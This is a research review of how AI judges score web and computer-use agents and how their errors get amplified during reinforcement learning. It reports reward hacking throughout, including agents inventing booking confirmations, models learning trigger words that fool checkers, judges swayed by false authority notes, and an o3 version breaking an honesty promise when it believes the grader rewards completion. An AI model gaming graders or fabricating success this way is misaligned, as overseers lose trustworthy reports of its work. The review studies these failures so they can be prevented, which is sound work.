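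The benchmarks' own checking programs had higher precision than any of the judges, at 83.8%, but their recall was only 55.9%, so they rejected many successful runs. One program, whose reference answer was "Acadia National Park", rejected a full sentence that named the park correctly. Such errors can greatly change an agent's measured success rate. On WebArena, a benchmark of self-hosted websites, the experts found that an agent based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded on 55.1% of tasks. The rate was 64.1% according to the GPT-4o judge and 30.8% according to the checking programs.

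Later audits also found that programs miss real successes. Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, re-examined 150 runs that five benchmarks had scored as failures. In 10.7% of them the agent had succeeded, and in another 4.7% the task was broken. They looked only at recorded failures, so their audit can't show how often the programs approve bad runs. *Agentic Reward Modeling* (2026) reports a check of both passed and failed runs on OSWorld-Verified, a benchmark of desktop tasks. Reviewers found no false positives among the runs that the programs had passed, while two annotators found 37 and 35 real successes among those the programs had failed. Where someone can write a good program, it is therefore a safer source of positive rewards than a typical judge.

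The results for side effects were much worse than those for success. An agent that buys several irrelevant products along with the right one should get a side-effect warning even if it completes the task. Lù and colleagues tested a judge based on GPT-4o mini with four combinations of inputs. Its precision was above 60% on success each time but only about 7% on side effects, meaning that more than nine in ten of its warnings were false. Even the most sensitive version missed almost a quarter of the real cases. GPT-4o mini is small and now old, so newer judges may do better. Still, a judge's accuracy on task success is weak evidence of whether it would notice an unwanted purchase.

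### The WebVoyager judge and WebJudge

The judge released with the WebVoyager benchmark is one of two older judges usually used for comparison. It reads the screenshots and the agent's final answer but not the list of actions. In *An Illusion of Progress?*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2025) compared it with human reviewers on the Online-Mind2Web tasks. With OpenAI's o4-mini as the underlying model, it agreed with them on 78.7% of runs. It erred mainly because agents' final answers often contained invented claims, which led it to approve failed runs. It also did worse on longer runs, because it had to read too many screenshots at once.

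Xue and colleagues designed WebJudge to avoid both problems. It lists the key requirements in the user's instruction. It describes each screenshot, rates its relevance from 1 to 5, and keeps those that reach a threshold. Finally, it decides whether the run succeeded using the requirements, the chosen screenshots and the list of actions. It doesn't read the agent's final answer, which removes one source of false claims but may make it harder to check a task that asks for information. With the same o4-mini model, WebJudge agreed with reviewers on 85.7% of runs.

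On AgentRewardBench, WebJudge reached a precision of 82.0%, while earlier judges had not exceeded 70%. Its precision was higher partly because it was strict about what counted as success. For the Claude 3.7 Sonnet agent on WebArena, it reported a success rate of 33.3%, close to the checking programs' figure and far below the experts' 55.1%.

Bu and colleagues also use WebJudge to judge finished runs, and in their own check it agreed with human annotators 90% of the time. The agreement rate alone doesn't show how many of the errors were false positives.

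### How the Universal Verifier works

*The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes the Universal Verifier, a more elaborate judge developed at Microsoft Research. It breaks the verdict into a series of smaller checks.

The verifier first writes a rubric from the user's instruction, before it receives the run. For the hotel task, the criteria might be searching for the right city and dates, choosing a room within the price limit and near the conference centre, and paying with the saved card. Each criterion is worth a number of points. Writing the rubric first prevents a problem found in an early version, where one model call both wrote the rubric and scored the run. That model tended to fit the criteria to the run, making them lenient enough for the agent to meet.

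Rosset and colleagues found other faults in rubrics written by a language model. Some added requirements the user never stated. One successful run was marked as a failure because its rubric required ticket prices and web links, when the user had asked only for a concert and some songs by its performers. Other rubrics penalized a single early mistake several times because later criteria depended on earlier ones. The verifier now scores each criterion on whether the agent acted reasonably given what it knew at that step. It also allows conditional criteria. For example, if the user would accept a twin room when no double is available, the criterion about twin rooms counts only if the screenshots show that no double was available.

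Next, the verifier scores how relevant each screenshot is to each criterion and selects the most relevant few per criterion. The calendar page might provide evidence for the dates, and the confirmation page for the payment. A judge that reads only the last few screenshots could miss the calendar.

The verifier then scores the rubric twice, first from the agent's text and actions and then with the selected screenshots. Where the agent's claims conflict with the screenshots, the screenshots take precedence. The verifier also penalises claims that no screenshot supports. In one run, the agent reported that an image-captioning model had improved a benchmark score by 6.2%, although the abstract it had opened gave 2.8%. The verifier caught the error, which a human reviewer could easily miss.

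A separate check looks for side effects, because a rubric written in advance can't list everything an agent might do wrong. One user asked an agent to compare two shops' delivery times for a car part, and the agent added the part to a shopping cart. The rubric didn't cover this, but the separate check found it.

The verifier finally gives two scores. The process score measures how well the agent carried out the task, as a share of the points on the criteria that applied:

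process score = points earned / points available

The outcome score is 1 if a reasonable user would consider the task done and 0 otherwise. An agent that chose the right hotel room but couldn't book it because the payment page went down could get full marks for process and zero for outcome, if it reported the problem clearly. An unrequested side effect almost always makes the outcome a failure but removes only part of the process score, depending on how serious it is. The last step classifies the agent's mistakes and locates them in the run.

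All this takes a lot of computation. For a run with 47 screenshots and three criteria, the verifier made 65 model calls.

### Results on CUAVerifierBench

Rosset and colleagues tested the verifier on CUAVerifierBench, a collection of 246 runs by one small agent, Fara-7B, with human labels for both process and outcome. Microsoft's annotators labelled 140 runs, and the company Browserbase supplied annotators for the other 106, which came from Online-Mind2Web tasks. The table gives the outcome results. The researchers ran the older judges once with their usual models and once with GPT-5.2, the model the Universal Verifier uses.

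| Judge and model | False positive rate, internal set | False negative rate, internal set | Kappa, internal set | False positive rate, Browserbase set | False negative rate, Browserbase set | Kappa, Browserbase set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager, GPT-4o | 0.45 | 0.24 | 0.31 | 0.60 | 0.12 | 0.13 |
| WebVoyager, GPT-5.2 | 0.10 | 0.44 | 0.43 | 0.28 | 0.18 | 0.36 |
| WebJudge, o4-mini | 0.22 | 0.33 | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.12 | 0.26 |
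| WebJudge, GPT-5.2 | 0.07 | 0.57 | 0.33 | 0.26 | 0.29 | 0.31 |
| Universal Verifier, GPT-5.2 | 0.01 | 0.32 | 0.64 | 0.08 | 0.31 | 0.58 |

The Universal Verifier had the lowest false positive rate and the highest kappa on both sets, but it also rejected nearly a third of the successful runs. This trade-off is better for training than WebVoyager's, though it still discards many good examples.

The stronger model made the older judges much stricter. On the internal set, WebJudge's false positive rate fell from 0.22 to 0.07, but its false negative rate rose from 0.33 to 0.57 and its kappa fell. Rosset and colleagues conclude that their verifier's advantage comes from its design and not from the model. In their other tests, the design did improve overall agreement, but the near-zero false positive rate also required a strong model. When they ran the whole Universal Verifier on GPT-4o, its kappa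 was 0.53, well above WebVoyager's 0.31 with the same model, but its false positive rate was 0.36.

The internal results are probably optimistic. The lead researcher refined the verifier over 32 experiments, guided by its agreement with these same 140 labels, and the annotators followed guidelines that reflected the verifier's own principles. The set is also small. The reported error rates imply that it contains about 59 failed runs, and a judge that approved none of them could still have a true false positive rate of up to about 5%.

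When most of an agent's runs fail, even a judge with a low false positive rate can approve many failures relative to successes. In the Browserbase set, the reported rates imply that only about 17 of the 106 runs succeeded. The Universal Verifier, with a false positive rate of 0.08, approved roughly 12 of those and 7 of the 89 failures, so its precision was only a little over 60%. WebVoyager with GPT-4o approved about 15 successes and 53 failures, for a precision of 22%.

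The choice of judge also changes the scores that developers report. On the WebVoyager benchmark, an agent based on GPT-5 succeeded on 90.6% of tasks according to the benchmark's own judge and 71.0% according to the Universal Verifier. Since the verifier misses some real successes, the true rate may be between the two.

### A broader test of newer judges

CUAVerifierBench covers one agent on the web. *OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested 27 models as judges on 1,019 runs by agents from four model families, on websites, phones, and Windows and Ubuntu desktops. Each judge read the last five screenshots along with the agent's reasoning and actions for the whole run.

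Claude Opus 4.8 had the highest accuracy, 89.7%, and approved about 11% of the failed runs. Most of the 27 judges were more lenient. Across all of them, false positives outnumbered false negatives three to one, and the most common mistake was accepting an unfinished task. Qwen3-VL-8B, which Yang and colleagues used as an off-the-shelf judge when they observed reward hacking, approved 40% of failed runs and almost every successful one. The two studies used different set-ups, but this leniency helps explain why their agent's training reward rose above its real performance.

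On a harder subset of 284 runs, Claude Opus 4.8 was still the most accurate judge, at 69.7%. About 70% of these runs were failures, so a judge that rejected every run would have done about as well. Human annotators had disagreed on most of the runs in the subset, so the result measures accuracy on hard cases rather than ordinary ones. It still matters for training because an agent that learns to produce convincing failures would generate more such runs.

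The judges relied heavily on the agent's written record of its reasoning and actions. When Sun and colleagues removed that record, accuracy fell by 7.2 points on average and 22.7% of verdicts changed. Changing which screenshots the judges saw altered only 5–7% of verdicts, no more than the 6–9% that changed when the same judge was rerun on the same input. Part of the reliance on the written record is reasonable, because the list of actions is evidence of what the agent did. Removing the reasoning but keeping the actions lowered accuracy by only 1.8 points, although it changed 11.6% of verdicts.

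On OSWorld, the pooled accuracy of eight judges fell from 76% to 57% once runs passed 16 steps, and their false positive rate rose from 20% to 37%. Sun and colleagues attribute this to the judges seeing at most five screenshots, which may not contain enough evidence about a long task. However, they compared the judges with the benchmark's checking scripts, which miss some successes, so a few of the apparent false positives may be correct.

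A majority vote of three top judges was only about one point more accurate than the best judge alone, because the judges tended to make the same mistakes. Specialised training helped more. Sun and colleagues trained a model with 9 billion parameters on about 97,000 judgments that several strong judges had agreed on, then trained it further on failures that looked like successes. Its false positive rate fell from 40% to 14%, but its recall also fell, from 98.9% to 86.6%. The model is also cheap enough to use in training. Sun and colleagues estimate that 51,200 verdicts would cost about $68 with this model and about $4,000 with Claude Opus 4.8.

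Another approach is to let the judge inspect the environment directly, as *VeriCUA* does by opening a saved file. Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded but Not Immune*, found that such judges can still ignore the evidence they find. They gave four tool-using judges a false note about the run, attributed to an authority. The note overturned up to 40% of correct verdicts, even though the judges had collected decisive evidence. Some judges checked the result, reached the right conclusion and then deferred to the note. Others invented support for the note or stopped investigating as soon as something seemed to confirm it. Simple countermeasures reduced the effect but didn't remove it. An agent's own claim of success carries less authority than such a note, so it might mislead these judges less often.

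### When reviewers disagree about success

All these figures are measured against human labels, some of which are doubtful. Rosset and colleagues had an expert review 30 randomly chosen runs that AgentRewardBench had labelled as successes and that had ended within the step limit. The expert rejected 8 of them. In one, the agent was asked to open the item whose picture showed a desktop screenshot, but it chose a phone screenshot. The 0.27 that the researchers call a false positive rate is the share of labelled successes that the expert considered wrong. With only 30 runs, the true share could plausibly be between 14% and 44%.

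This was one person's review under the Microsoft team's own guidelines, so it doesn't prove that the original experts were mistaken. But if the stricter labels are right, some approvals that counted as correct were errors, and some rejections that counted as false negatives were correct. AgentRewardBench's scores would then have been too high for lenient judges and too low for strict ones.

Annotators working on the same project also disagree. On the AgentRewardBench runs that two people labelled, they agreed 89.3% of the time. In *OSReward*, three annotators were unanimous on 75% of runs, and senior reviewers settled the rest. Some disagreements come from the choice of scoring rules. Sun and colleagues count a correct answer as a failure if the agent didn't obtain or confirm it through the environment. Rosset and colleagues forgive an agent that rounds a price of $5.95 to $6, but not one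 that adds a warranty to the user's order.

Another problem with the Browserbase labels is that annotators could revise them after seeing the Universal Verifier's verdict. The results in the table use the revised labels. Against the original labels, which the annotators assigned on their own, the verifier's kappa was only 0.39, and it rejected 62% of the runs they had considered successful. The annotators' agreement with each other before they saw the verdict was higher, with a kappa of 0.57. For outcomes, then, Rosset and colleagues' claim that their verifier agrees with people as well as people agree with each other holds only with the revised labels.

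The annotators changed 34 outcome verdicts, 31 of them from success to failure, in line with the verifier. Some of these were real corrections. One annotator had approved a run meant to find the cheapest used Porsche meeting certain conditions, then learned from the verifier that the search results showed a cheaper one. In other cases, the annotators may have deferred to the verifier's confident explanation. They never saw deliberately wrong verdicts, so the study can't distinguish corrections from deference.

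A more important limit for training, which better labels would not fix, is that nobody had trained the agents in these accuracy tests to win the judges' approval. The same limit applies to the *Gaia2* verifier's test results. The agents' failures were mostly ordinary mistakes, such as a wrong filter or an unfinished purchase. A more direct test is to train an agent on a judge's verdicts and then measure its success separately. *SeekJudge* (2026) reports that agents trained with its judge did at least as well on test tasks as agents trained with programmed rewards. For most judges, the published false positive rate applies only to the start of training, before the agent has had any chance to raise it.

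## When does training turn a judge's small errors into large ones?

A judge's errors grow during training when the agent can learn to cause them. Random errors mostly just slow learning down, but if the judge reliably approves one kind of failure, training can make that failure common even if it was rare before. Researchers have observed both outcomes in language models, and the judge's error rate before training does not reliably predict which one will occur.

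### Random errors

*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero et al., 2026) calls an error *random* if its probability depends only on whether the attempt actually succeeded, and *systematic* if it also depends on the task or the agent's output. For example, a judge that approves any failed booking whose report contains a confirmation number makes systematic errors, and the agent can learn to supply the number.

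Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, derived the effect of random errors on GRPO. Let *p* be the agent's true success rate, FPR the judge's false positive rate and FNR its false negative rate. A successful run earns an average reward of 1 − FNR, and a failed run earns FPR. The difference between them is

J = 1 − FPR − FNR

The average reward over all runs is μ = FPR + Jp. GRPO subtracts this average from each reward and divides by the standard deviation σ. On average, then,

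advantage of a successful run = J(1 − p) / σ

advantage of a failed run = −Jp / σ

and the gap between them is J/σ. A perfect judge has a J of 1. The judge in the earlier hotel example, which wrongly approved 20% of failures and wrongly rejected 20% of successes, has a J of 0.6. When the agent succeeds 40% of the time, the gap is 1.21 with this judge and 2.04 with a perfect one, so the signal is 59% as strong. When the agent succeeds only 10% of the time, the gap is 1.37 instead of 3.33, or 41% as strong. The loss is just as large when the agent succeeds 90% of the time. This judge's random errors therefore slow learning most on tasks that the agent almost always fails or almost always completes, because they also change σ.

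If J is positive, training makes success more common. If J is zero, the verdicts carry no information and the policy changes at random. If J is negative, the judge approves failures at a higher rate than successes, and training makes the agent worse. Every judge in the CUAVerifierBench comparison had a positive J, from 0.28 for WebVoyager with GPT-4o to 0.67 for the Universal Verifier. If their errors were random, all of them could train a good agent, though at different speeds.

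Rad and colleagues tested the prediction by flipping verdicts at random while a 3-billion-parameter model learned to write Python programs. Accuracy rose when J was positive and fell when it was negative. Their theory also predicts that an agent trained with any positive J eventually becomes as accurate as one trained with a perfect judge, but real training stops much sooner. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, reports that at a J of 0.3 the model in this experiment scored 16.0 when most errors were false negatives and 14.6 when most were false positives, compared with 20.8 under correct rewards. A KL penalty can also keep accuracy below what the model would reach with correct rewards, however long training lasts.

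The formula leaves out differences between models. In an experiment that Gupta and Joshi cite, researchers flipped the rewards on 40% of questions, which gives a J of 0.2. Qwen2.5-7B still improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on a mathematics test, compared with 75.9% without the flips. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when they flipped only 30%, even though J was higher, at 0.4. In another experiment, entirely random rewards raised a Qwen mathematics model's score by 21.4 points, although the theory predicts no systematic gain. Researchers disagree about whether the training algorithm, memorised test questions or the model's existing strength explains the result. Of the 46 studies in the survey that trained a model, 44 used a Qwen model, so anything peculiar to Qwen models could affect much of the evidence.

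### Errors that the agent can repeat

Egashira and colleagues trained two small models to add and subtract long decimal numbers. Because a program could check every answer, they could deliberately put an error in the reward and still measure true accuracy. With correct rewards, accuracy rose from about 20% to about 90%.

Gupta and Joshi report a test in which the checker approved any answer containing the word "Certainly". The model learned to start with this word but still did most of the arithmetic correctly, and its accuracy levelled off at 64.3%. When the trigger was "python", accuracy fell to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under correct rewards. The model had started writing Python-like code followed by an invented result.

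The two words had different effects because they appeared in different kinds of answers. Answers that began with "Certainly" usually contained proper working, so rewarding them did little damage. But once nearly every answer earned the reward, the runs in a group had the same score and GRPO had no score differences to learn from. Answers with "python" usually contained bad working, and training reinforced both the bad working and the word.

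Egashira and colleagues measure the difference with the *conditional advantage*, the average advantage that answers containing the trigger would get from a perfect judge. They repeated the experiment with many three-token triggers. Common triggers led to collapse if their conditional advantage was negative and to a plateau if it was positive. Rare triggers with a negative value died out, but those with a positive value could also spread, because training reinforced them along with correct answers.

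The checker's initial error rate did not predict these outcomes. In another test, the checker accepted any answer within a certain distance of the correct one. The false positive rate climbed to nearly 100% by about step 50, and accuracy levelled off. The researchers then halved the range to cover errors in only one direction. This checker made fewer mistakes at the start but produced a worse model, probably because it encouraged consistent over- or underestimation.

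False negatives did less harm, even when extremely common. A checker that rejected every correct answer in English had a false negative rate near 100% at first. One model learned to answer in Chinese and the other to fool the language detector with repeated words, and both then improved at arithmetic.

Egashira and colleagues mostly removed the plateau by using a perfect checker to assign rewards on one step in ten, but they needed it on every second step to prevent a collapse. In most cases, the model kept using the trigger even then, but combined it with correct reasoning.

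An optimiser can find such errors without seeing the checker's code. Ray (2026), in *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, wrote deliberately faulty checkers for tool calls that send emails, schedule events or run searches. One required the right fields but ignored their contents. In 98 of 100 trials, a simple search needed at most two attempts to find a wrong call that earned a reward. Ray supplied the pool of candidate calls and trained no language model, so the result doesn't show how quickly a web agent would find one. Checking the values in each call removed more false positives than any other single fix.

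### How a 3% error rate can become 90%

Suppose the hotel agent succeeds in 30% of runs and fails plainly in 69%, for example by running out of steps. In the other 1%, it books nothing and invents a confirmation number. The judge approves 70% of the successes, 2% of the plain failures and 90% of the invented confirmations. Its false positive rate is (0.69 × 0.02 + 0.01 × 0.9) / 0.70, or about 3.3%, and its J is about 0.67, so the judge looks good on the agent's current runs.

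Training with a KL penalty maximises the average reward minus β times the KL divergence, a measure of how far the policy has moved from its starting point. The best policy π multiplies the starting probability π₀ of each behaviour *y* by exp(r/β), where r is the reward, and rescales the results to add up to 1:

π(y) ∝ π₀(y) × exp(r(y) / β)

A smaller β lets the policy move further. If each behaviour's reward is its approval rate, the results are as follows.

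| | True success | Plain failure | Exploit | Judge's approval rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 30% | 69% | 1% | 23% | 3.3% |
| β = 0.3 | 77% | 18% | 5% | 59% | 21% |
| β = 0.1 | 80% | 0.2% | 20% | 74% | 89% |
| β = 0.05 | 35% | under 0.1% | 65% | 83% | 90% |
| β = 0.03 | 4% | under 0.1% | 96% | 89% | 90% |

The judge approves more runs at every step down the table, but true success peaks at about 87%, near a β of 0.16, and then collapses. At first, most of the gain comes from eliminating plain failures. After that, the agent can increase its reward only by replacing real bookings with invented ones. The exploit starts out 30 times rarer than success, but it earns 0.2 more reward, so the formula multiplies the ratio of exploits to successes by exp(0.2/β), which is about 7 at a β of 0.1 and nearly 800 at 0.03.

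The judge's standards stay the same, but its false positive rate rises because almost all the remaining failures are of the one kind it approves. If the same 3.3% error rate were spread randomly across all failures, true success would exceed 99% at a β of either 0.1 or 0.03.

Training favors the exploit in this example only because the judge approves it more often than real success. If the judge approved 95% of successful runs and still approved 90% of invented confirmations, true success would be about 99% at a β of 0.03. False negatives therefore waste good runs and can also help exploits. A strict judge that rejects nearly a third of successes, as the Universal Verifier did, gives an advantage to any exploit it approves more often than real success. The agent might remove that advantage if the rejected successes share a feature it can learn to avoid, as the arithmetic models learned to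 avoid English.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton described this rise and fall in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They used one large reward model as a stand-in for human judgment and trained other reward models to imitate it. As they optimised a language model against an imitation, the score from the imitation kept rising, while the score from the stand-in rose and then fell. Their experiments used single replies from models that are now old, but the basic pattern still appears in newer work.

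The formula gives the policy that training approaches but doesn't show how fast it gets there. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), a behaviour grows in one GRPO step in proportion to its frequency multiplied by its average advantage. In the hotel example, success starts with a frequency of 0.30 and an advantage of about 1.11, which gives 0.33. The exploit has a larger advantage, 1.58, but a frequency of only 0.01, which gives 0.016. Training therefore strengthens real success about 20 times as much as the exploit at first. A short training run could end with a better agent and no sign of the exploit, although a longer run with the same judge would go wrong.

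This also helps explain why rare, harmful triggers died out in the arithmetic experiments. The checker there approved every correct answer, so the trigger never earned more reward than honest work. Rad and colleagues show that when two behaviours earn the same reward, GRPO tends to favour the one that was more common at the start.

### Three studies with natural errors

Egashira and colleagues introduced their errors deliberately. Three other studies trained models with judges or tests that made mistakes on their own, and they came to different conclusions.

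In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to answer medical and science questions, with a judge deciding which rubric items each answer satisfied. Before training, the weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, wrongly credited 10.3% of all medical items and 19.8% of all science items, as measured against three frontier models. The strong judge, GPT-OSS-120B, wrongly credited 4.8% and 5.5%.

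Every 25 steps, the researchers measured what share of the items the judge had newly started to credit were rejected by all three frontier models. With the weak judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 21% on medical questions and between 19% and 28% on science questions. Medical runs with models of 14 and 32 billion parameters showed the same rise under the weak judge.

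A rising share of wrong credit doesn't prove that the answers were getting worse, because the model may already have satisfied most of the items it could legitimately satisfy, leaving mainly errors among the newly credited ones. But the model trained with the weak judge also declined on a separate medical benchmark, HealthBench. Its score peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the model trained with the strong judge was still improving at the end.

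Both judges made the same kinds of mistakes throughout, such as crediting a two-part item when the answer covered only one part. Training increased the number of mistakes without changing the proportion of each kind. The strong judge also couldn't correct for what the rubrics left out. Gupta and Joshi report that judges working without a rubric preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4% of prompts. Training had made answers more complete, but less accurate and less concise.

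Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, found almost no harm from a different set of errors. Zhang trained models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters on 250 short Python exercises. Some runs used the exercises' original tests, about three per exercise, which accept some wrong programs, and the others used about 100 stricter tests per exercise. Zhang registered the main comparisons before collecting the data, which prevents choosing the most striking result afterwards.

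After 400 steps, the original tests had inflated the main model's training reward by 8.37 points, but its success on new exercises was only 0.20 points lower than with the stricter tests. The share of wrong programs that earned a reward stayed flat in two model families and fell in the third. It also did not grow when training continued to 800 steps. Nearly half of the wrongly rewarded programs in the main model's runs contained real bugs, so the errors were not just disagreements between test suites.

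Zhang's exploratory analysis suggests that training selected mistakes the models already made, rather than teaching them to exploit the tests. The untrained models produced the same wrong outputs. In the largest category of errors, all 55 wrong programs were different from one another, and none showed signs of deliberate cheating.

Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026), in *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, compared 12 judges as sources of reward on medical, legal and financial questions. They trained models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters and had three frontier models score the results. One judge, Gemma 4 26B, came within one point of the best judge on average and cost 98.8% less than the frontier models' grading. The researchers picked it after seeing the results, so this doesn't show that a developer could have identified it in advance.

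The study measured each judge's agreement with the frontier models by the F1 score, which combines precision and recall. Agreement was informative about training results but did not rank the judges reliably. On difficult medical questions, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen3 8B both had an F1 score of about 0.76. The 8-billion-parameter model trained with Gemma as the judge was among the best, while the one trained with Qwen3 8B as the judge did worse than before training. Qwen3 8B was also the starting policy in that second case, which may have mattered, but the study doesn't establish the cause. Training with a much weaker judge, which had an F1 score of 0.54, also left the smallest model worse than before training.

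### What could explain the different results

| Training task | Model size (parameters) | Kind of error | Effect during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic with planted triggers | 1.7 and 7 billion | The same word earns a reward on every task | Accuracy stalled or collapsed when the trigger spread |
| Medical and science answers, weak judge | 7–32 billion | Credit for partial or loosely related content | Wrong share of new credit rose |
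| Medical and science answers, strong judge | 7 billion | The same kinds, but about a seventh as many | No upward trend |
| Short Python programs | 1–1.5 billion | A different wrong program on each exercise | Flat or falling |
| Medical, legal and financial answers | 1.7–8 billion | Not classified | Not measured; final scores depended on more than agreement |

The best explanation is that training amplifies a judge's error when the same error can earn the model a reward on the next task. A word that always raises the score can spread quickly. Covering only one part of a two-part requirement also earns credit under many rubrics. But a faulty sorting program that happens to pass three tests doesn't help on an exercise about dates, so the model has no general trick to learn from it. Gupta and Joshi similarly conclude from the wider literature that an error's effect depends less on how often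 it occurs than on whether the model can find and reproduce it.

Model size seems less important. A 1.7-billion-parameter model readily learned the arithmetic triggers, and the rubric results were similar from 7 to 32 billion parameters. Zhang's models were the smallest, though, and may have been too weak to discover an exploit.

Training length doesn't explain the contrast by itself either. The arithmetic checker's false positive rate neared 100% within about 50 steps, whereas Zhang saw no growth after 800 steps. Length does matter when an exploit is hard to find. In one experiment from the survey, models exploited six of eight planted judge biases after 68 to 478 steps and never exploited the other two. Chance matters too. In another experiment, 5 of 10 runs with the same setup collapsed, mostly because the model learned to submit empty answers, which the judge approved.

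The cheap-verifier results are compatible with the rubric study because the two measured different things. Plesner and colleagues compared final scores, and a model can improve its score substantially while also learning some exploits. Average agreement also counts every rubric item equally, but GRPO depends on how the judge ranks competing answers to the same question. Two judges with the same F1 score can therefore give very different training signals.

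None of these studies involved training a web agent, and Gupta and Joshi found no training studies of judges for long agent tasks. The closest evidence is Yang and colleagues' experiment on live websites, in which a lenient judge's reward rose while success on a separate benchmark fell behind. The result for J should carry over to web agents because it depends only on yes-or-no rewards and group comparison, though the size of the effects may differ.

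Web agents probably face both kinds of systematic error. A judge might accept the wrong date format on one booking site, which would help the agent only there. A judge that accepts unsupported claims in the final report can be exploited on every site. This error resembles the arithmetic triggers and is more likely to spread. Since successful agents also report success, the conditional advantage of a confident report may be positive at first. Egashira and colleagues' results would then suggest a plateau rather than a collapse, where the agent still completes many tasks but stops improving on the rest.

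A developer can test whether training has enlarged a judge's errors by measuring them again on runs from the middle and end of training. In the weak-judge runs of Mahmoud and colleagues, the training reward reached its maximum at or near the last checkpoint, so a developer could not have used it to decide when to stop. A better measure compared the probability the model gave its rubric-guided answers with and without the rubric in context. It peaked within 100 steps of the checkpoint that the frontier models preferred.

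### Separate tricks or general reward-seeking

Writing "Certainly" helps an agent only when the checker rewards it. An agent could learn a more general strategy of working out what the grader rewards and providing it. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, call a model *reward-seeking* to the extent that its beliefs about the grader guide its behaviour. This is hard to detect in normal use because, as long as the grader rewards what the developers want, a reward-seeking model behaves the same as one that follows the developers' intentions.

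Researchers from Apollo Research and OpenAI changed a model's beliefs to separate the influence of what its grader rewards from the influence of what OpenAI's leadership values. They trained two copies of the model on different sets of invented documents. One set said that the grader rewards completing the task and the leadership values honesty, while the other said that the grader rewards honesty and the leadership values completing the task. The researchers gave both copies the same task and compared their behaviour. They used training to instil these beliefs because a capable model might recognise such a statement in its instructions as a test.

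They applied the method to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. In one coding task, the model could finish only by breaking an explicit promise to be honest. A late version broke the promise 87% of the time if it believed that the grader rewarded task completion, and 9% if it believed that the grader rewarded honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%. Across 14 coding evaluations, later versions also followed the grader's programming style preferences more. Their responses to other authorities changed comparatively little.

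The late version already broke its promise at close to the 87% rate before the researchers changed its beliefs, so the documents about task completion didn't make it much less honest. The belief that the grader rewarded honesty had a larger effect and made it keep its promise. Its good behaviour in that condition may have depended on the reward it expected.

Training on exploits may strengthen a model's general tendency to reward hack. Højmark and colleagues applied the same test to a version of gpt-oss-120b that had learned to cheat on programming tests. Beliefs about the grader shifted its behaviour by 86 percentage points on average, compared with 33 for the original model. This suggests at least some reward hacking carries over to new situations. It is consistent with OpenAI's finding that cheating and probing increased together during one training run, though neither result comes from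 a web agent.

Two theoretical projects try to explain when training would favor the general strategy of reward-seeking. *Physics of RL* uses a simple mathematical model to propose that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely. In this model, reward-seeking can become dominant with enough variety, even if it was very rare at the start. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues, introduces a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more or less common, and tests it on several models and training set-ups. Such measurements could help developers find and change the tasks or rewards that encourage an unwanted trait.

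Developers train web agents on many different websites so that they learn general skills and not the quirks of one site. If the variety hypothesis is right, this could also push agents to learn what their judge approves. The same judge may score the runs on all the sites, so learning this would increase their reward on every task, whereas a trick that depends on one site's layout would earn little.

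## Do rewards for each step prevent reward hacking?

Rewards for each step don't prevent reward hacking by themselves. They help an agent learn which of its actions were useful, and a step judge can flag a bad action before the agent takes it. However, an agent rewarded at every step may get more reward by repeating steps than by finishing the task, and step judges make mistakes just as outcome judges do. Several methods remove or weaken the incentive to repeat steps, but none of them corrects a judge that approves the wrong step.

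### Why score steps at all?

If the agent enters the wrong dates at step 12 of a 50-step booking, an outcome reward discourages all 50 steps equally, while a judge that scores each step could penalize only step 12.

It could also do so before the agent acts, as Kim, Chae and colleagues (2025) argue in *Web-Shepherd*. In mathematics, a model can write eight solutions and let an outcome reward model pick the best one. An agent that books a non-refundable plane ticket eight times can't get refunds for the seven extra tickets, so it has to choose between options before each action.

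Deciding what a step is worth is hard. *StainFlow* (2026), a method for scoring steps on graphical interfaces, addresses the problem that a program can check the final state but nothing in the environment rates a single click. The benefit of a useful action may appear only much later, and successful runs contain redundant actions. Developers also have to choose what the score means. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes models that predict whether a step is correct in itself from models that predict how much it contributes to final success. In a hotel booking task, for example, opening the photo gallery is a correct step but contributes nothing to the booking.

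A *scalar* process reward model takes the task, the history and the proposed action as input and outputs one number without an explanation. Developers typically train it on steps labelled right or wrong, or on pairs of actions where one is better. A *checklist* model first splits the task into subgoals, then estimates the agent's progress on each.

### Web-Shepherd, a checklist model

Kim and colleagues describe Web-Shepherd as the first reward model trained to assess the steps of web agents. Human experts wrote instructions and carried them out on real websites. At each step, the researchers sampled five alternative actions from various models, discarded those that matched the expert's action or looked like another valid route, and used the rest as examples of bad actions. This gave about 40,000 pairs of a good and a bad action. GPT-4o used the instruction and the expert's run to write a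 checklist for each task, usually of three to five items. The items are deliberately coarse, so that "filter the results" covers applying the filters in any order.

In use, the model writes its own checklist from the instruction. For each proposed action, it writes feedback and then rules on every item with "Yes", "No" or "In Progress". (WebArbiter, a later step judge, takes the idea of reasoning before ruling further.) The score uses the probabilities that the model assigns to those words, averaged over the *L* items:

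r = (1/L) × Σ [P(Yes) + 0.5 × P(In Progress)]

For the hotel task, the items might be searching for the right nights, choosing a suitable room, entering the guest's details and paying. If the agent proposes clicking on a room rate and the four items score 0.95, 0.75, 0.10 and 0, the action scores 0.45. The agent samples several candidate actions and executes the one with the highest score.

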